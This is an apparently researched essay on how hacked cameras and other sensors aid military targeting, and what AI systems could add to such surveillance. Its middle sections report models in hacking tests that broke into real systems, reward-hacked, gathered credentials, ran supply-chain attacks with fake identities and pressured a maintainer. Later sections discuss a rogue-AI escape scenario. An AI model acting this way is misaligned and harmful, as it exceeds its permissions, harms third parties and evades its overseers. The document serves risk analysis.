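On 28 February 2026, in the first strikes of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Israeli aircraft killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader. Two days later, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before and was sending the images to its own servers (reprinted in The News International as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei*, 2026). One camera near Khamenei's compound was especially useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars.

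Israel used such details to build what intelligence officers call a *pattern of life*, a record of someone's routines. A month of pictures of a parked car can show which shifts its driver works, and cameras on other streets can show the driver's route home. If the driver is always on duty when a certain minister travels, the two are probably connected. Israel's files on the guards included their addresses, working hours, routes and usual assignments.

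Knowing a routine also makes exceptions easier to notice. If several ministers' drivers turn up on a morning when they are normally off duty, the ministers may be meeting. An Israeli intelligence official told the Financial Times that in a city you know well, "you notice a single thing that's out of place".

Other journalists heard similar accounts. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) cites two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, who may be the same people the Financial Times interviewed. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR that hacked traffic cameras had let Israel locate Khamenei, but NPR had not independently confirmed the Financial Times' reporting (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026).

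Israeli officials have an interest in making their enemies feel watched, so the Iranian evidence is important. In September 2025, the deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, who had no reason to flatter Israeli intelligence, said publicly that all the cameras at Tehran's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". Israel probably had access to many of the cameras, but the claim that it had access to "nearly all" of them still depends on a few anonymous sources.

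If the accounts are right, the access also survived several warnings. Kang and Mednick report that one group leaked footage from a Tehran prison in 2021 and that another claimed in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. Iran kept its cameras running because it was using them against its own protesters. An intruder may therefore keep its access even after the owner suspects a breach, if the owner can't do without the cameras.

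### What else Israel needed

The cameras were one of hundreds of intelligence sources. Israel had also penetrated Tehran's mobile phone networks, and on the day of the strike it disrupted parts of about a dozen phone masts so that the guards' phones would seem busy to anyone calling with a warning. The Financial Times' sources considered a human informant working for the CIA "more concrete" than the cameras and phones. Israeli military doctrine required two senior officers to confirm the target's location independently. The aircraft then fired as many as 30 precision weapons.

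In *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*, Barnes, Bergman and colleagues give most of the credit to the CIA, which had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would be at the compound that Saturday morning. They don't mention cameras. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) adds recruited insiders, hacked payment platforms and intercepted messages to the list of sources. Israeli officials told its reporters that they had been monitoring Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the past year, and that a classified AI platform searched the material from all these sources for clues.

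Even this might have been useless if Khamenei had sheltered underground. He was above ground when the missiles struck, although one person told the Financial Times that he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs couldn't have reached. A month later, Israeli officials were still puzzled that he and his advisers had met in central Tehran while an American fleet waited nearby.

An earlier attack shows how hard it is to work out what cameras contributed. On 16 June 2025, Israel bombed a bunker where Iran's Supreme National Security Council was meeting. Kang and Mednick attribute the discovery of the meeting to Tehran's cameras, citing Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link* attributes it to the phones of bodyguards waiting outside, based on interviews with 16 Iranian and Israeli officials and officers. Both could be true,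 but the second account has better support. Israel knew where the council was and hit the bunker's entrances with six bombs, but nobody inside died.

Getting into the cameras probably took a lot of preparation too. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that they were on a private network closed to the internet. He thinks the hard part is getting into such a network, since the cameras inside may not even require a password. Another researcher, Paul Marrapese, told Kang and Mednick that a scan in 2026 had found nearly 2,000 unprotected cameras in all of Iran, while the government has installed tens of thousands in Tehran alone. Israel's reported access therefore went far beyond what such a scan could find.

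### How long the advantage lasts

Uren (2026) argues in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that hacking gave the attackers a large advantage for only a few hours. When the bombing started, Iranian officials changed their routines and went into hiding. About four hours into the attack, Iran cut off the internet nationwide. Uren suspects that very successful hacking makes such drastic responses more likely.

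Later events only partly fit this. By the end of March, Israel counted more than 250 other senior Iranian officials killed since the first strike, so it was clearly still finding people. Nobody has said how many of them it found through cameras. Phones may have been more useful by then, because guards carry them wherever they go. An Israeli official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that guards who couldn't use their phones on duty checked them as soon as their shifts ended.

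People who suspect they are being watched can also mislead the watcher. On the night before the war, Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual spaces at military headquarters so that Iranian spotters wouldn't take them as a sign that war was near. The generals evidently understood that their cars could give them away, as parked cars in Tehran gave away Khamenei's guards. NPR's source also said that American aircraft parked in southern Israel as a distraction while Israel prepared its own jets elsewhere.

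### Finding out where the missiles landed

An army that fires a missile into another country usually can't see what it hit. Commanders rely on *battle damage assessment*, which means finding out what a strike hit and how much damage it did, to decide whether to fire again and whether to correct their aim. Satellite pictures can help, but they may arrive hours later, or sellers may withhold them, as in the 2026 war. Local television may also show the damage, unless the authorities censor it. According to the Financial Times, Iran hacked cameras in Jerusalem during the June 2025 war to see damage that Israel had kept off the air.

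The first public warning came during that war from Refael Franco, a former Israeli cybersecurity official. After missiles hit high-rise buildings in Tel Aviv, he went on the radio to urge people to turn off their home cameras or change the passwords, according to Bloomberg's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025). He said Iranians had been trying to connect to cameras to learn where their missiles had landed and improve their precision. He offered no specific evidence, according to The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*.

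*New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that a hacking group working for Iran's intelligence ministry gained access to a server with live video from Jerusalem on 17 June 2025. Iran launched missiles at the city on 23 June. AWS says the timing "is not coincidental", but the dates alone don't establish that. The war was in its fifth day when the group reached the video, and Iran was already firing missiles at Israel, so almost any intrusion that week would have come shortly before an attack. There is good evidence that the group had access to the video, but not that this affected where the missiles went.

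AWS also describes another Iranian group that searched location data for a particular ship on 27 January 2024. Five days later, Houthi forces in Yemen, who are allied with Iran, fired at the ship, but the missile was ineffective. The Iranian group had hacked cameras aboard a vessel in 2022, but AWS doesn't say that it was the same ship.

### The camera attacks of 2026

When the next war began on 28 February 2026, Check Point, an Israeli security company, saw a sharp rise in attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus. It saw similar activity in parts of Lebanon on 1 March. Check Point attributes the servers used in the attempts to Iranian groups. Most of these countries were also facing Iranian missiles, and Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) calls the pattern "consistent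 with" battle damage assessment.

Check Point observed attempts to hack cameras but no successful intrusions, and it infers the purpose of the attempts from the places and dates. Iran could also have wanted to follow troops or choose new targets. In the best-known case, Iran reportedly took control of a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the building in June 2025. Check Point repeats this report without adding evidence.

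Check Point suggests that defenders could treat a rise in camera hacking as an early sign of an attack. That would be difficult, because Check Point also saw waves of activity against cameras in Israel and Qatar on 14 and 15 January, when Iran was expecting an American strike, but the war didn't begin for another six weeks.

The confirmed number of hacked cameras in Israel is small. The "hundreds of thousands" in the headline of Ynet's *Iran trying to hack hundreds of thousands of Israeli security cameras* is the article's estimate of how many such cameras are installed across the country. Israel's National Cyber Directorate had identified just over 40 cases. According to Insurance Journal (2026), its head later put the total at some 50 in three weeks, and the directorate said that officials had quickly dealt with them. The real number is probably higher, because the directorate can count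 only the intrusions it finds.

Fifty cameras would rarely include one that faces the right building. Iran would also need someone to recognise the place in the picture and work out how far the missile had missed. Even then, the correction would help only if the next missile was accurate enough. Knowing that a missile missed by 500 metres is of little use when missiles of that type often land a kilometre from where they are aimed.

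### What cameras added

The cameras seem to have been most useful in Tehran, where Israel could watch the same streets for years. They showed details that nobody would have written down, such as where a driver liked to park. They could also confirm what other sources had suggested. Amit Assa, a former officer in Israel's domestic security service, told Kang and Mednick that seeing a person's face on a screen helps commanders decide whether to strike. Cameras seem to have helped more with finding vehicles and soldiers in Ukraine, and with seeing the results of an attack in Israel.

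No army in the published cases relied on cameras alone. Russia also used stolen shipping records, and Israel used phones and informants. Israel might have killed Khamenei even without the cameras, since the CIA already knew about the meeting. The cameras may have made the attackers more confident without changing what they did.

A misaligned AI system would start without most of this support, but it might not need human analysts, because software already does part of their work. Russia uses software to look for military vehicles, and Raz Zimmt, who once served in Israeli military intelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI had let Israel use data that was "previously impossible to process". An AI system might also have aims that don't require weapons, and knowing people's routines could then be useful with much less support, though no published case tests that.

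The time surveillance takes may be harder to replace. Building a pattern of life takes weeks or months, however fast the software is, because the people being watched have to repeat their routines. An AI system that had just gained access to a city's cameras would have a current view of the streets but couldn't yet identify which parked cars were unusual.

### Why failures are harder to find

When an intelligence service helps kill a head of state, officials want to talk about it and newspapers want to report it. If the service watches a car park for a year and learns nothing, the public will probably never hear about it. Suppose armies carry out 100 camera operations and 10 prove useful. If journalists learn about five of the useful ones and five of the other 90, half the operations they know about will have succeeded, although the true rate is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but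 the known cases will overstate the success rate whenever successes are easier to discover than failures.

Defenders do publicise some failed intrusions. Calcalist's *Israel thwarts Iranian cyber campaign targeting security personnel* reports that Israeli agencies stopped several Iranian attempts to gather intelligence, in which hackers sought access to cameras, among other things. But defenders can report only the intrusions they notice, and they can't know about the more ordinary failure in which someone gets into a camera and finds the picture useless.

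Some successes also stay secret, because an army that still has access to an enemy's cameras has every reason to keep quiet. The Financial Times noted that some details of the Khamenei operation may never become public for this reason. Anyone judging from the known cases will therefore probably overestimate how often a hacked camera is useful and underestimate how many cameras armies have hacked. They may also overestimate how much cameras contributed to those cases, because an official who wants to protect an informant can say that the information came from a camera.

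## Can today's AI systems break into devices and interpret what they record?

To use Tehran's traffic cameras, Israel reportedly had to get into a network that was probably closed to the internet, then find the few useful details in years of pictures. An AI system acting alone would need both abilities. During 2026, AI systems became much better at breaking in, and that progress is well documented. Tests of how well they interpret video and images are less informative about surveillance, because they mostly use selected clips and photographs, not weeks of footage from a hacked camera.

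### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

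Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it didn't in this one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

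The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly like an attacker who already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials or internet connection. All 23 successes were against the same network, which was smaller than most companies', so they are much stronger evidence about Zero Energy than about networks in general.

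Even so, the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

This kind of skill makes little difference when a camera accepts a factory password, as CameraSwarm showed. It could matter much more for targets that an attacker can't break into by guessing passwords, such as a manufacturer's fleet platform, a satellite operator's archive or a city's closed camera network.

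Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to testing devices. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, runs a test called FrontierCyber in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The share of challenges solved rose sharply between two generations of OpenAI models:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
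| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult. The scores also don't measure success rates against cameras specifically, since they combine results from many kinds of product.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models taking hacking tests had acted against real systems outside the tests.

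The most extensive case involved several OpenAI models, mainly an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. They also got into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

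OpenAI concluded that a main cause was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The models were looking for answers to a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They had improvised a message board without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Most of the models already had the answer they needed but had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

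OpenAI also blamed its own lack of safeguards. It monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but did not do so in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

This disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems. In the third, a model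 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the models had internet access during these tests, although the test instructions said they had none. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

That explanation fits some runs better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but that never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious software would be wrong if the internet was real, then concluded again that everything was simulated. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better.

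AISI deliberately gave its models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

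AISI thinks the models strayed partly because the task was very hard and some of the instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI also hadn't told them what they could use the internet for. But some models strayed even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior. AISI can't yet say when the models understood that they were dealing with real people.

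At AISI, 8% of runs went wrong, compared with 0.004% at Anthropic. The difference is weak evidence about which organisation's models are safer, because Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents and AISI's figure comes from a single difficult test with open internet access.

OpenAI (2026) reported another case, in which one of its models broke into a real website during a test at Irregular because the site had the same name as a fictional target. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer. In most of the cases that summer, the models used basic methods such as exposed credentials.

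The models reached servers, databases and online accounts, and none of the three organisations' statements mentions a camera or any other sensor. But Anthropic's models exploited weak passwords, among other flaws, and many cameras can be broken into the same way. The incidents also suggest that an AI intruder can go unnoticed for some time. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in late July about incidents that went back to April, and neither of the two it managed to reach had detected anything.

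### Did the models want to watch anyone?

The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can get into real systems that nobody directed them to target. The models were trying to finish hacking tests, so there is almost no evidence here about whether they have an interest in surveillance. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

In OpenAI's account, some models stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is the closest match to the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although the models had all started with the same kind of test. Other models read the message board and declined to take part.

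AISI has since tested this kind of behaviour in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects. AISI says that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The result shows that the model will sometimes break rules to complete a task, but the 29.2% rate applies only to situations like those AISI built. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that accompany the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during hacking tests more than a hundredfold.

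The hacking tests weren't designed to show whether a model seeks surveillance. Researchers could test this by giving a model access to cameras that its task doesn't require and seeing whether it uses them. On the evidence so far, a model seems more likely to break into a camera because it is stuck on a difficult task and the camera would help than because it seeks surveillance. For instance, if a model had to find out whether a shipment had left a warehouse, it might treat a badly protected camera across the road much as OpenAI's models treated Hugging Face.

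### Criminals and states using AI agents

People are also directing AI to break into computer systems. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs, originally built by security professionals for authorised testing, that let an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. They combine these programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

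Artex is the program receiving the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. Martin does not mention cameras or other sensors when reporting either the NCSC's warning or the Commission attack.

It is hard to tell how much AI has increased the total number of attacks. Three weeks before the NCSC's warning, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both observations could be true if attackers are using AI for intrusions they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

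The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. AI lets them search faster and more thoroughly, at low cost, so they can now find in minutes a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years. Cameras and recorders are vulnerable to this because many still have the same weak password or unpatched software as when their owners installed them.

The attacks are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Easy detection helps a company whose staff monitor its network much more than it helps a family with a camera over the front door.

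### Understanding a long video

An AI system with access to a camera still has to work out what the pictures show. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 500 videos, each 20 minutes to two hours long, which people had filmed with wearable cameras. The test has 12,976 questions, each with five possible answers, designed to make a model combine information from different parts of a video. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 37.3% right, compared with 85% for human experts and 20% for guessing.

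That model is several generations old, and newer ones are much better. On *Video-MME*, a 2024 test by Fu, Dai and colleagues with 900 videos of up to an hour, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75%. Google reported 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. The two tests differ in difficulty, so their scores can't be compared. Results from 2025 are best treated as a minimum for what models can do at the end of 2026.

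Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could run a surveillance operation. Each question specifies what to look for and includes the right answer among the options. Someone watching a street may not know in advance what will matter, as with the guards' parked cars in Tehran. The tests also use videos in which something happens, whereas a camera above a car park may record nothing of interest for days.

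Models can miss short events because many of them process only a sample of a video's frames. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, which is enough to detect a lorry unloading but may not be enough to read the number plate of a car that is in view for only two seconds.

### Working out where a picture was taken

An intruder who breaks into cameras one at a time may not know where they are, because internet addresses often give only an approximate location. Hunt.io could locate only some of the cameras in Operation CameraSwarm.

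AI systems can estimate where a photograph was taken from the picture alone. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on street-level photographs from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where they are. Given four views of a place, the model identified the country about 92% of the time, and more than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the correct location. It also won all six of its matches against one of the world's best players. General-purpose models later became good at this without specialised training. In 2025, Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, narrowly lost a five-round game to OpenAI's o3.

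An error of 25 kilometres is small enough to sort hacked cameras by region but far too large to find a particular street. The game also uses outdoor scenes, with road markings, plants and signs as clues, while many household cameras show a living room or a cot. But an intruder can gather more clues than a player can, because over several days a fixed camera may record a bus number or the name on a delivery van, either of which could identify the street.

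None of this is necessary for an intruder who gets into a fleet platform that stores addresses, as Verkada's did.

### Reading satellite images

General-purpose models have had more trouble with satellite and aerial images. *GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than 10,000 questions about these images, covering tasks such as classifying scenes, counting objects and detecting changes. The best model answered about 42% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly twice what guessing would achieve.

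*Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) documents a typical weakness in GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model could describe a satellite image well but was poor at locating and counting the objects in it. A model with that weakness might correctly report that a picture shows a busy port but miscount the ships, and the count is often what the customer wants to know. Small objects such as cars are even harder to locate and count.

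These results are old too, and they probably understate what current models can do. They also provide little evidence about software trained for one job, such as finding ships. An AI system that can write and run programs could use such software instead of interpreting the image itself.

### Watching thousands of cameras at once

A model that can understand one video still needs a way to receive and process video from many cameras. Receiving video from a botnet the size of Mirai would be very difficult, but a smaller network is manageable. At a modest 1 megabit per second each, a thousand cameras would need a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which one well-connected server can provide. Defenders could still notice the steady stream of outgoing video.

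Processing the video is more expensive. AI companies measure a model's work in tokens, small units of text or image data. Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 models puts video at roughly 300 tokens per second, so a day of footage from one camera comes to

300 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 26 million tokens.

In 2025, Google charged $0.30 per million tokens of video input for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its cheaper models. At that price, watching one camera costs about $8 a day, and watching a thousand costs nearly $8,000 a day. A typical successful run against Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay for only about three weeks of video from one camera. Newer models may be cheaper, and a system running on stolen computers would avoid the charge, though it would still need the computers.

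Checking one picture a minute instead of one a second would cut the cost of monitoring a camera to about 13 cents a day, but a car in view for five seconds would then appear in a picture only about 8% of the time (5 ÷ 60). Simple motion-detection software could pick out the moments worth checking, but it would help less on a busy street, where something is nearly always moving.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when software checks a very large number of people or vehicles. South Wales Police scanned crowds with facial recognition when Cardiff hosted the Champions League final in June 2017. According to the force's figures, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. The force partly blamed poor-quality pictures of the people it was looking for. Facial recognition has improved a great deal since then, but someone using hacked cameras has no control over their angle, lighting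 or focus.

An AI system could check a few thousand alerts much faster than police officers could. Rechecking can correct a careless mistake, but it can't identify a face that is too blurred to recognise. This limit matters more for some targets than for others. The Russian service that searches hacked cameras for military vehicles has an easier task than someone looking for one person in a crowd, because few other things on the road look like a tank on a lorry.

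## How much would sensors add to what an AI system could learn by other means?

At Google's 2025 prices, an AI system would spend about $8 a day watching one camera. It could often learn the same things more cheaply by searching the web, reading email or buying phone location data. Breaking into the camera is useful only to the extent that the pictures add to what the system can already find out.

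The delivery robot from the first section shows how quickly that value can shrink. Checking a traffic camera for a closed street raised its expected score from 7 points to 10. Suppose the city also posts road closures online, and the notices are right 90% of the time. A robot that follows them can expect

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points,

so the camera now adds 0.6 points instead of 3. If the notices are often out of date and right only 60% of the time, following them gives 7.6 points and the camera adds 2.4. Sensors are therefore most valuable where the other sources are poor or late.

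### Chess in which only one player sees the board

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argues that sensors would matter a great deal. In its scenario, an AI model abandons its assigned task and secretly copies itself across the internet. If the model could routinely hack surveillance devices, including smartphones, it would have "constant insight into what humans are planning". It could then use the computing power it would have spent guessing what its opponents were doing to think several moves ahead.

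The post compares this to a chess game in which White sees only the white pieces and the black pawns, while Black sees everything. When Black moves a piece other than a pawn, White learns of it only if the move captures something or gives check, so White will often have to guess where Black's queen is.

In this game, Black can see White, but White can't see most of Black's pieces. Sensors would help an AI system see its opponents but wouldn't hide it from them. Staying hidden gets harder if the system is copying video from thousands of cameras.

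The chess analogy also fails to distinguish knowing where people are from knowing what they plan. In ordinary chess, both players see every piece, but neither knows what the other intends. Cameras likewise provide knowledge of positions. One might show six people entering an office, but not whether they are meeting to discuss shutting down an AI system. The post's claim about plans is much more convincing for smartphones, which also contain people's messages.

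### Winning without seeing the board

In fog-of-war chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program that plays it better than any human. Obscuro lists every arrangement of the pieces that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million. It analyses a random sample of at most a few hundred and looks for a move that works well across them, and it can also bluff. Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill, then beat the top-ranked human 16–4.

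A strong enough player can evidently beat people without seeing what they are doing, which suggests that a very capable AI system could manage without cameras. But the fog probably weakened Obscuro's play. Obscuro lost four of its 20 games, whereas top chess engines hardly ever lose to people in ordinary chess with equal pieces. Some of that difference may come from Obscuro being a less refined program.

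Obscuro's method also depends on the board being small. Zhang and Sandholm warn that it wouldn't work directly in more complex games, where a program couldn't store every possibility. The same problem would arise in a city, because nobody could list everything its residents might be doing. In the game Obscuro plays, the number of possible positions can grow from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves, so a look at the board can be very valuable at one point and nearly worthless a few moves later.

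The LessWrong post borrows its approach from *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, in which the blogger titotal tested how large a head start an amateur needs against the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish lost about 90% of the games when it started without its queen, about half without two bishops, and only about 2% without a rook. titotal concluded that enough resources can defeat superior intelligence, and that people might have such an advantage over a rogue AI system if they discovered it early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers. But titotal also expected secret information to favour the more intelligent side. Obscuro's four losses are a small reason to doubt that, since hiding the board seems to have helped the human.

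Later engines did much better when they started with missing pieces. In a reply to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a fairly strong player describes "getting crushed" by a version of the engine Leela that starts without its queen. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played Leela engines, most of which started without a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the event suggests that a master with an extra rook is no longer guaranteed to win.

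According to one of the replies, these engines choose moves on the basis that their opponent will play like a strong but imperfect human, whereas Stockfish's are based on perfect play by the opponent. Both players could see the whole board, so Leela's advantage came from a better model of how people make mistakes. An AI system could build such a model from old records of what people have said and done, without watching anyone live.

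### Email, location data and the open web

Text takes far less computation to process than video. A 200-word email is about 270 tokens, fewer than one second of video uses at the rate Google gives for its models. The email may include who is meeting, when and why, and a program can search a million emails for a name. Russian military intelligence used stolen shipping records to learn things about aid to Ukraine that cameras couldn't show.

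Records of where people go are often for sale. Many phone apps record their users' locations for advertising, and companies called data brokers resell the records. Each record has a device number instead of a name, but the addresses where a device is usually found at night and during the day reveal a good deal about its owner. Israel reportedly spent years watching Tehran's streets to learn routines of this kind.

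*Targeting the EU*, an investigation by the German site netzpolitik.org and other newsrooms, used about 278 million location records from Belgium, obtained as free samples. The samples included 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters, 756 at the European Parliament and 543 at NATO. The reporters worked out the home addresses of five current or former EU employees, three of them in senior positions. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026), one of the reporters says his sample covered only two weeks.

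Armies seem to be using such data too. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) quotes a letter in which US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says it has received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. The letter doesn't identify the adversaries or indicate whether any attack followed.

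Identifying the devices' owners used to take skilled people many hours. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could do it alone. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agents had only these simulated locations and the public web. The researchers had confirmed that 25 of the volunteers could be identified from public information, and the agents correctly named 18 of those 25. They gave only one wrong name. In a comparable 2007 study, a researcher using simpler software named about 5% of 172 drivers.

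Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. Counting the failures, that makes

43 × $2.24 ÷ 18 ≈ $5.35

for each correct name, which is less than a day of watching one camera. The price leaves out the location data itself, and the volunteers may have been easier to find than most people, since 33 of them appeared by name on a company website. Even so, the agents failed to name more than half of the 43.

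*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities from their text alone. According to the paper, AI companies probably can't block this reliably, because each step looks like harmless searching or summarising.

The people being observed can't notice when somebody reads public web pages or buys a dataset, but copying video from a thousand cameras creates traffic that defenders could notice. This difference matters less for a handful of cameras, because few families check how much data their doorbell sends, and even Cloudflare didn't notice that an intruder had accessed its office cameras.

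Bought location data can be out of date, incomplete or partly fabricated. According to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*, the newest dataset in the EU investigation dated from July 2025, about four months before the article was published. Brokers promise subscribers a constant supply of fresh data, but they sometimes pad it with invented devices. A digital rights activist who gave the reporters her phone's advertising number appeared in their records only once. People who leave their phones at home or turn off location sharing may not appear at all.

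Cameras can depend on these other sources too. About 122,000 cameras in the United States read number plates automatically, according to the R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity*. The article also reports an audit of the system in Los Angeles, where 337 alerts over two months correctly identified stolen cars. In another 161, the plate matched the alert but the car was not stolen. These errors more likely came from the list of stolen cars than from the cameras, since officers had confirmed that the cameras read those plates correctly, although R Street attributes the errors to poor camera accuracy.

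### AI systems that owners connect to their cameras

Hacking may be unnecessary, because owners have begun to give AI systems access to their sensors. Since October 2025, Google has been replacing the assistant on its home cameras, doorbells and speakers with Gemini for Home. Older cameras sent alerts such as "person detected", while Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the example of an assistant that can tell when a delivery driver leaves a package on the porch and walks away.

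Google's Gemini for Home assistant can search recorded events, summarise the day and recognise faces that the family has labelled. It can also check a live picture, and Droid Life's *Gemini for Home Becomes Ultimate Pet Spy* (2026) reports that users outside the United States can now ask, for example, whether the bins are out front. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that events the assistant detects can also set off other devices in the home.

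According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, only an adult who administers the household's account can turn on Gemini's camera features, and that person chooses which cameras to include. The assistant's written descriptions can mention nine kinds of sound, including barking, breaking glass and gunshots, but not speech. The microphones can record voices, so Google could change that restriction in an update.

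Businesses and police forces have connected AI to larger networks:

- **Company buildings.** AI in security systems now detects and ranks events and "sometimes initiates a response", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *When Surveillance Becomes Intelligence and Risk Becomes Invisible*. In 2026, *Ambient.ai unveils agentic physical security* announced a product that uses AI to help security teams monitor sites and investigate incidents.
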